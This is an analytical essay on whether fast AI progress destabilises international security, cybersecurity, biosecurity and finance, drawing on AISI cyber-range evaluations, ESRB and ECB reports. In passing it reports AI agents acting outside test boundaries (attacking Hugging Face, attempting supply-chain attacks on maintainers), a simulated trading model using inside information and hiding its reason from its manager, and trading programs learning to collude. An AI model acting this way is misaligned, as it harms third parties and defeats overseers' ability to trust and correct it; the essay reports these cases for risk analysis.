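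To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which acts of sabotage would lead to which responses, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in or around AI chips that enforce or prove how people use the chips, might help with inspections. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to obtain such arrangements. But the arrangements are promises about future behaviour, so they face the same commitment problem that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

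It would also be hard to say when a state had crossed the line, because the same data centre can serve ordinary customers and train a model for military research, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. If each side believes the other would not go to war over this, the threat of missile strikes will not deter either of them. But they add that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself at explosive speed.

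Sabotage can probably delay an AI project, but deterrence works only if both sides expect that sabotage will succeed and that the conflict will go no further. Faster progress makes deterrence harder because it leaves less time to tell a threatening project from a harmless one. Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other and do serious damage before anyone can step in. Hotlines between leaders might be too slow to stop it.

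### Why a lead in AI might matter less than people suppose

If a lead in AI brought only a modest military advantage, the declining state's chance of winning would fall to about 0.4 and a deal would be possible. Fearon takes roughly this view in his chapter of the RAND volume, arguing that AGI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even an enormous AI-driven boom would not let another country conquer it safely.

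To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is only about 13%. Even at 99.9% per target, there is about an 18% chance that at least one survives. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

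One cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once, so a calculation that treats each weapon as a separate target would not apply. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. He also doubts that missile defence would protect an attacker, since a threatened state could use decoys, smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or deliver them under the sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

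Fearon still thinks AI could harm nuclear stability. States might respond to a threatened deterrent with a costly and dangerous arms race, and fear of a first strike could make an intense crisis worse. He also finds it plausible that AGI would be more destabilising if it arrived faster, because panicked responses would be more likely.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the argument to conventional war. War is competitive, so opponents learn to be unpredictable, and even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have failed. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Against a well-prepared defence, it might find the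 way through with the fewest losses, and those losses could still be heavy.

AGI would also act faster than people, and Weisiger accepts that this could be an advantage. In Ukraine, however, each side has answered the other's drones with jammers and nets. Equipment that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would constantly need to replace what it lost. Military victory might not achieve much politically either. The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the government it wanted. Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI militarily would gain less than people suppose, and that preventive wars over it should be unlikely.

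This argument's weak point is that past wars may be a poor guide to something much cleverer than people. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that no sensible policy follows if people may imagine any capability at all for AGI. That seems a good reason not to plan around limitless capabilities, but it does not show that a surprise is improbable. Where AI still depends on factories, sensors and supply lines, Fearon and Weisiger's argument is stronger.

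Weisiger makes one important exception, saying that military AI will be politically destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about how much it can do immediately. Some leaders do talk that way. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Could faster progress be more stable?

Kreps argues that the danger comes more from the long uncertain period before AGI arrives than from AGI itself. When states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend, they assume the worst and arm against it. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period if governments and leading companies could follow each other's progress through published tests, records of computing power and similar evidence.

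AGI could then make crises easier to manage. Kreps imagines governments and companies running separate forecasting systems, with shared rules for testing them. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could simulate how its rival would interpret the move and what might follow. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences would give diplomats a basis for negotiation. She accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stayed secretive, and that leaders might trust a flawed forecast too much.

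Shortening a dangerous period helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. For example, a 1% chance of war each year adds up to about 18% over twenty years, but only about 5% over five. If the rush raises the annual chance to 4%, the five-year total is about 18% again. Brundage expects a rush to have this kind of effect, because competitors will cut corners on safety and the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. In 2025 she assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer-based tasks better and more cheaply than people.

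More information also does not solve a commitment problem. In the two-period illustration, both states know that the balance is about to collapse, and the declining state attacks because it knows this. Better information helps when the truth is reassuring, as it would be if Weisiger is right that a lead is worth little, but it would be dangerous if one state really were about to disarm the other. Fearon also doubts that AGI could predict whether a crisis will end in war, or that anyone could check such forecasts against enough real cases to know if they were any good.

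Kreps's argument supports fast progress only if that progress is also transparent, and speed may make it less so. Anthropic has already withheld evidence about its speedup to avoid helping other developers. States that feared for their security would have stronger reasons to hide what they were doing.

### The triple risk of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a race to AGI exposes each country to the risks of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. They doubt preventive war is likely for now, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a race would increase the danger of war by raising fears of a shift in power and encouraging states to automate military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones. It could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan, which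 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Losing control is different because the winner of the race might not benefit. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race favours whoever takes less care. Brundage sees signs of this among companies. Outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He wrote in 2025 that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did. He grants that better safety processes explain some of the shorter testing. Commercial competition is also only indirect evidence of how states would behave.

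If leaders took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, they would have a selfish reason to slow down, since even winning the race could be a disaster. They would also have another reason to sabotage a careless rival. Hendrycks and colleagues count on this, expecting states to act against a project whether the fear is that its owners will control the AI or that they will fail to.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race between the US and Chinese governments has properly begun. They argue that China does not talk or act in public as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has allowed some advanced Nvidia chips to go to China. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was doing so.

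They advise putting safety research ahead of winning and sharing methods for keeping AI under control, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing has a drawback if the same method also helps a rival build more capable AI. But a state that has learned a safety method can keep using it if relations worsen, so this kind of help does not depend on anyone keeping a promise later.

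## Whether attackers gain faster than defenders in cyber and biological security

A hospital cannot bargain with every criminal who might break into its computers, as a state might with a rival, so it has to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. An AI model that finds a flaw in a program helps defenders repair it and attackers exploit it. Rapid progress favours attackers if they can use such a model sooner than defenders can.

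### The exposure window

When a software maker releases a fix, it also reveals that there was a flaw. Customers start installing the fix, and attackers start building an attack on those who haven't installed it yet. The exposure window is the time needed to install the fix minus the time needed to build the attack:

*W* = *D* − *A*,

with both times counted from the release of the fix. If *W* is negative, the fix is in place before the attack is ready. These numbers are invented:

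| Situation | Time to install (*D*) | Time to build an attack (*A*) | Exposure window (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers | 14 days | 21 days | None |
| Fast attackers | 14 days | 6 hours | 13.75 days |
| Fast attackers, defenders twice as fast | 7 days | 6 hours | 6.75 days |

In the second row, the defenders work as fast as before. Their two-week routine was safe only because attackers needed three weeks. Doubling their speed still leaves them open to attack for nearly a week.

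The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a company has to install 12 urgent fixes a year, arriving at random times, and each opens a window of 13.75 days. On average it has 12 × 13.75/365 = 0.45 windows open, and at least one is open about 36% of the time. If AI triples the number of flaws that people find, at least one window is open about 74% of the time. The company is then exposed for most of the year instead of about a third of it. This fits the definition of destabilising because the company has less time to recover between shocks.

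The formula leaves out flaws that attackers find first. Defenders also need time to notice such a flaw and write a fix before anyone can install it.

### What the European Systemic Risk Board expects

In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*. The paper concludes that frontier models have raised cyber risk to the EU financial system and that there is not yet a fully effective way to reduce it.

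Finding a critical flaw in commercial software used to be slow work for a few specialists. Banks could therefore rank flaws by severity, fix the worst at once and leave the rest for later. Each flaw needs its own assessment, so many severe ones at once would overload the process. Delaying the minor fixes is also less safe now, because AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

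The ESRB makes a similar argument about time. Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately, and the maker often has up to 90 days to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. Attackers used to need more time after that to turn the flaw into a usable attack. A model can now compare the repaired program with the old one, work out what changed and build an attack, reportedly in well under a day. The ESRB expects the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks to shrink from weeks to hours. In some critical systems nobody can develop, test and install a fix that quickly.

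Rushing out a fix is also risky, since a badly tested one can take down the system it was meant to protect. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which involved no attacker but may have cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

Banks also share software, cloud providers and open-source components, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. This is relevant to premise 4, that the harm spreads. A bank that installs every fix promptly can still lose a service if its supplier does not.

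The ESRB expects attackers to lead in the short to medium term because defenders face constraints that attackers don't. Banks must keep services running, follow rules on testing changes, and wait for suppliers. They also rely on volunteer-maintained software that may not keep pace and on old systems designed with little thought for security. In the long run, the ESRB thinks defensive uses of AI will probably outweigh offensive ones, as with earlier technologies. It supports this forecast less well than its claim that defenders are slow. It gives no dates for either period and acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited.

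Three hypothetical scenarios, to which the ESRB attaches no probabilities, show how things might escalate:

- Criminals use AI against small banks, other small financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Some crypto firms go bankrupt and one bank fails, but the wider system absorbs the losses.
- A few powerful states spy on large banks and financial authorities for a long time. Services run normally while foreign competitors profit from the stolen information.
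- A state attacks payment and clearing systems, spreads false information to frighten the public, and then leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in. The disruption becomes systemic.

Only the last is plainly destabilising in the sense used here. In the spying scenario the system keeps working, although a spy with access to a bank's computers could later shut them down.

### Testing AI as an attacker

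The best public evidence on what attackers could do with AI comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a run that stops partway still counts as progress. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

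AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a cyber range, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

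In the same publication, AISI revised its estimate of the trend, using a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. In November 2025 it had estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and these models solved nearly all of them.

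A 100-million-token run costs only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI figures in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on this test.

Cheap attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations, because criminals saved tailored attacks for valuable targets. An attack is profitable on average if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the reward. If a target is worth $10,000 and a tailored attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the attack must succeed more than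 half the time. If an AI agent can make an attempt for $85, one success in 117 attempts is enough. Small firms that were never worth the trouble then become worth attacking.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

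### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completes The Last Ones, never solved Zero Energy.

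GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

Most headlines left out some of the result's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach internal systems directly, though without login credentials, so they did not have to break in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and that AISI had switched off one Windows defence because it clashed with the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, AISI calls the results a floor because it thinks better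 tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve them.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the range's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. That comparison seems more important for a typical company, which may also lack a capable security team.

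In September 2026, before these results, OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation for OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

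### What attackers have done so far

Real attacks look cruder than those in the tests. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous tools, some of them free to download, to break into organisations and disrupt their work. The attackers mostly exploited weak passwords and carelessly exposed systems, and did not need new flaws or known flaws that lacked a fix. The NCSC says AI can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

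The exposure window is different in these cases. A default password has no release date for its fix, because the owner could have changed it at any time. If the owner never does, *D* has no limit, and the organisation is safe only until an attacker checks for the password. Checking takes little effort with AI, so attackers can gain a great deal from models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

This is also the most hopeful part of the evidence, because the remedies are well understood. The NCSC advises organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and repair flaws within hours instead of days. Organisations have had this advice for years, but ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that attackers used four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts,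 in 88% of the incidents at large organisations. As with the neglected safeguards that the Singapore Consensus describes, the delay is mostly in adopting known remedies.

### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have tried to offset the attackers' advantage by giving defenders strong models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak let selected technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments use restricted models to find and repair flaws. The aim is to fix as many flaws as possible before criminals have similarly strong models, which gives defenders roughly seven months if open-weight models are that far behind.

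Early access helps some defenders more than others. Once a Glasswing member finds a flaw and the software maker releases a fix, every other user is newly exposed until they install it. A large bank may do so within a day, while a small hospital may take a month. So early access removes hidden flaws, but it also gives slower organisations more published fixes to keep up with.

Defenders' access also depends on governments. It went mainly to American institutions at first, then to institutions in some EU countries. The ESRB reports that Anthropic later suspended access to its latest models for all customers, citing the need to comply with US export controls that restricted the models to US nationals. By the time of the July report, Glasswing had effectively halted. European banks had been preparing their defences with a tool that a foreign government could take away at short notice. Criminals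 using stolen or open-weight models do not face that risk. The US government may have had good reasons to limit the spread of a dangerous capability, but the restriction also kept it from allied defenders.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and train AI agents to attack. They argue that refusals and filters cannot stop someone who controls an open-weight model, and that a defender who only looks for flaws cannot predict which ones an attacker will use. The agents would work only inside audited cyber ranges, and developers would use the results to train separate defensive agents. One objection is that someone could steal the attacking agents. Agents under test have also acted outside their boundaries, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

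A model's skill on a cyber range also doesn't establish how useful it would be to a defender. *When AI leaves the lab*, which describes the UK government's trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence, cautions that tests in synthetic environments give a limited picture of real use.

### Whether more effort eventually favours defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into some contests, including the search for software flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

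A simple model shows how. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of the other. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not fixed. If the defender installs a fraction *s* of its fixes in time, the attacker's chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *sq*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*q*) | Attacker gets in if every fix arrives in time | Attacker gets in if 90% of fixes do |
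|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

Even when attackers and defenders are equally good at searching for flaws, the balance between them changes as both improve. When both search very little, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search more, each finds flaws the other has missed, and the attacker needs only one. Once both find almost every flaw, the defender has fixed nearly all the ones the attacker could use.

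The last column shows that late fixes can keep the defender from becoming safe. If one fix in ten arrives late, the attacker still gets in 68% of the time when both sides find 99% of the flaws. Better searching can't solve this, because the delay is in installing the fixes. The model also leaves out changes to the program. In practice, developers keep adding code, much of it now written by AI, and new code brings new flaws. Formally verified software would help by leaving both sides fewer flaws to find.

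This pattern fits the ESRB's forecast that attackers will lead early and defenders later. Faster progress might shorten the dangerous middle period if installation speeds up along with discovery. So far, there is much better evidence for faster discovery than for faster installation.

### Biology

A software maker can copy a fix to a million computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine came almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally quick. When people are exposed for that long, it makes little difference whether an attack takes weeks or hours. The main protection against engineered pathogens is that very few people can make one, so the important question is whether AI allows more people to do it.

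The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

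The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people (5.2%) did in the AI group and five (6.6%) did in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. On the clearest of these, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish. Pooling the results afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

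The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone use the equipment teaches more than reading about it. Attacking a computer network doesn't require this physical skill, because the model can carry out its own instructions.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, which suggests that AI did not have a large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

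The trial by Hong and colleagues provides even less evidence about later models. Participants used models from mid-2025 and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Later systems may make fewer mistakes, and novices may get better at questioning them. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But it tested novices, so the results do not show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

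## How fast AI development could disturb the financial system

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them ask for it back at once. Investment funds have a similar problem when many investors withdraw together. AI could start such a rush if a supplier that many firms share fails, if trading models all sell at the same time, or if AI investments financed by debt lose money. Fast AI progress does not contribute equally to all three risks.

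### When many firms lose the same supplier

Suppose a cyberattack or a faulty update shuts down a cloud provider that many banks use. Customers of those banks can't make payments. From outside, nobody can tell a bank with a technical fault from one that has run out of money, so cautious depositors and lenders withdraw their money from both. The banks then have to raise cash by selling assets quickly at low prices, which lowers the value of similar assets at banks that never used the failed provider.

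When banks share a supplier, a crisis becomes more likely even if no single bank becomes less reliable. For example, ten banks might each have a 1% chance of losing their payment system in a given week. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, the chance that at least half the banks are down in the same week is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same supplier, the chance is one in 100.

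AI models are becoming another service that many banks share. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and chair of the ESRB, said in an October 2026 speech reported by The Brussels Times that nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, mostly with limited autonomy. She also said that US export controls had cut Europe off from two advanced models in June. The provider restored one weeks later, she said, but only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. Losing a model would do much more harm to a bank that relied on it for payments or lending than to one that could fall back on older tools.

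Regulators are most worried about cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In August 2026 it published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England. His most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. According to the FSB's summary, he warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack. In its July stability report, summarised in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, the Bank of England had reached a similar view, though it still considered British lenders resilient.

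Fast progress matters in this channel because attackers may be able to use new models before defenders have adapted. But the damage also depends on how long an outage lasts and whether banks have another supplier ready. Banks can improve both without knowing how fast AI will advance.

### When trading models react alike

The ESRB's scientific advisers have warned that firms relying on similar AI models could respond to a shock in the same way and so reinforce price movements. Suppose ten firms hold the same share, which trades at 100, and each sells its holding once the price falls to a level it has chosen in advance. Each sale lowers the price by 2. If bad news takes the price to 95 and one firm sells, the further fall can trigger sales by others.

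| How the ten firms respond | Firms that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| All sell at 95 | 10 | 75 |
| Selling levels are 3 points apart (95, 92, 89 and so on) | 1 | 93 |
| Selling levels are 1 point apart (95, 94, 93 and so on) | 10 | 75 |
| At 95, seven sell and three buy | 7 | 87 |

When the firms follow identical rules, a fall of 5 points becomes a fall of 25. When their selling levels are 3 points apart, the first firm's sale lowers the price only to 93, which is too high to make the second firm sell. A gap of 1 point is too small to help, because each sale lowers the price by 2 and so still makes the next firm sell. In the last row, firms that see the fall as a bargain offset some of the selling, assuming each purchase raises the price by 2.

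*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, notes that markets can sometimes compensate for naive traders, but only if those traders' errors are independent. Two firms that license the same model may share its errors without communicating.

Herding can happen without advanced AI. Many people blame portfolio insurance, a simple set of rules for selling as prices fell, for deepening the stock market crash of October 1987. AI could make herding worse if a few models replaced the varied judgments of many people, or if the selling finished before anyone could step in. Rapid progress might add to the risk by pushing firms to adopt the newest model before supervisors had seen how it behaved in a crisis. Giving the same model different data and instructions at each firm might preserve some variety, but nobody yet knows how much.

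In a 2026 survey that Lagarde cited, only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. She thought the share might rise, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). This low share makes widespread herding by autonomous AI unlikely today. But it doesn't show how much money those managers control, and people who approve every trade themselves can still herd if they all follow the same model's advice.

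### Trading programs that learn to collude

Lagarde also cited research in which trading programs learned to collude in a simulated market without communicating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a study by Dou and colleagues that fits her summary. The programs in the study act as speculators with private information about what an asset is worth. Each uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries different trades and comes to favour those that earned more. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, yet they learn to trade less on their information than competing traders would, which earns them higher profits.

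Speculators can each earn more if they all hold back. If a speculator knows that a share is too cheap and buys a lot of it, the price rises and the bargain disappears. If all the speculators buy only a little, the share stays cheap for longer. Dou and colleagues found two ways that trading programs keep holding back. In some markets, a program that trades more aggressively leads the others to do the same, so it gains nothing. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage is not too large. In other markets, all the programs have the same bias in how they learn. For example, early bad luck might teach them all to avoid aggressive trading. The review calls this "artificial stupidity", and it persists even in efficient markets.

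In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong simulated market makers, the firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Their learning programs settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. The paper also notes that adding more programs to a market does not necessarily bring prices back to the competitive level.

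Collusion of this kind overcharges investors but does not cause a crash by itself. It could make a crash worse, because it also reduces liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price, as Dou and colleagues found. If each sale in the ten-firm example pushed the price down by 3 instead of 2, spacing the firms' selling levels 3 points apart would no longer stop the fall, and the price would end at 65.

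Supervisors might also struggle to find out why a program traded as it did. In another simulation that Lagarde cited, a model acting as a trader at an investment firm used inside information, although it had been told that management disapproved, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. These experiments show what such programs can do in simplified settings, but they are weak evidence of how often programs would behave this way in real markets.

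### AI investment paid for with debt

The ECB expects large American technology companies to have invested about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026). Much of this pays for data centres. The hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that rent out computing power on a huge scale, used to fund construction largely from their earnings. In 2026 most of them began spending more than their businesses bring in. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that they have issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States this year.

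Borrowing creates leverage, which magnifies gains and losses. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, with $20 million from its owners and $80 million in loans. If the data centre loses 10% of its value, the owners lose half their money. If it loses 30%, the owners lose everything and the lenders are $10 million short.

Much of the industry's leverage is hard to see. A hyperscaler can sign a long lease on a data centre that another company owns, and the owner can borrow against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre is ready for use. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, published with the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, Puga and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, had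 more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments by mid-2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, quotes them calling these commitments "debt-like in economic terms". Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* puts the total more exactly at $4.5 trillion, nearly four times the 2025 figure. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

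Circular financing also makes the demand for AI hard to judge. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the laboratory's own customers have paid nothing. The deal can still work out well if those customers come later, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses both future sales and the value of its investment. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, counted more than $100 billion of stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups. Alphabet and Amazon also report gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, so optimism about AI directly raises their profits.

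The ECB also found that many of the loans last longer than the useful life of the chips they pay for. If a company repays a loan in equal parts over ten years and its chips are obsolete after five, it still owes half the money when it needs to replace them.

### Who would bear the losses

Euro-area banks have lent the AI industry little so far. By June 2026 they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, and the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* reports that the ECB calls the banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks but considers safeguards less developed for investment funds and other non-banks.

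In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026) expected losses to reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices. American technology and AI companies make up between 16% and 26% of non-banks' share portfolios. If those companies lost 40% of their value, the portfolios would lose roughly 6% to 10%. Investors might then withdraw money from funds, forcing the funds to sell other shares and bonds. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, described this chain of events in a November speech, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. In his August letter, Bailey wrote that investors' growing use of borrowed money could amplify a fall.

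By early November this had not happened. Lagarde reported that bond sales by hyperscalers had only slightly and temporarily affected similar corporate bonds in Europe, and had not significantly affected government borrowing costs. But some investors were becoming warier. Hyperscalers had to pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, which the ECB thinks may mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. Dagens PS's *Festen slut enligt ECB* reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November report named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The survey measures how worried these contacts were, which is weak evidence of how likely a crash is.

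### Whether fast progress is the danger

AI investments can fail because progress is too slow. Lagarde's letter reports that analysts expect earnings per share at large American technology companies to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would roughly triple in three years. If they grew by 25% a year instead, they would nearly double but still end up 36% below what investors had expected. Companies that had borrowed based on the higher forecast could then struggle to repay.

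Bailey made this point about timing in a speech in Zurich in November 2026. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst* quotes him as saying that the world may well move faster now, "but still the timing may not live up to market expectations". He also called himself an "optimist on AI" and thought it could raise long-run growth in many economies by making them more productive. Bailey (2026) expressed both views in an earlier speech, saying that AI would probably be the next general-purpose technology but that its gains might take time and depend on further innovations. Debts fall due on fixed dates even if the gains come late. The ECB goes further and says that lenders could lose money even if AI transforms the economy, because companies may have built too many data centres.

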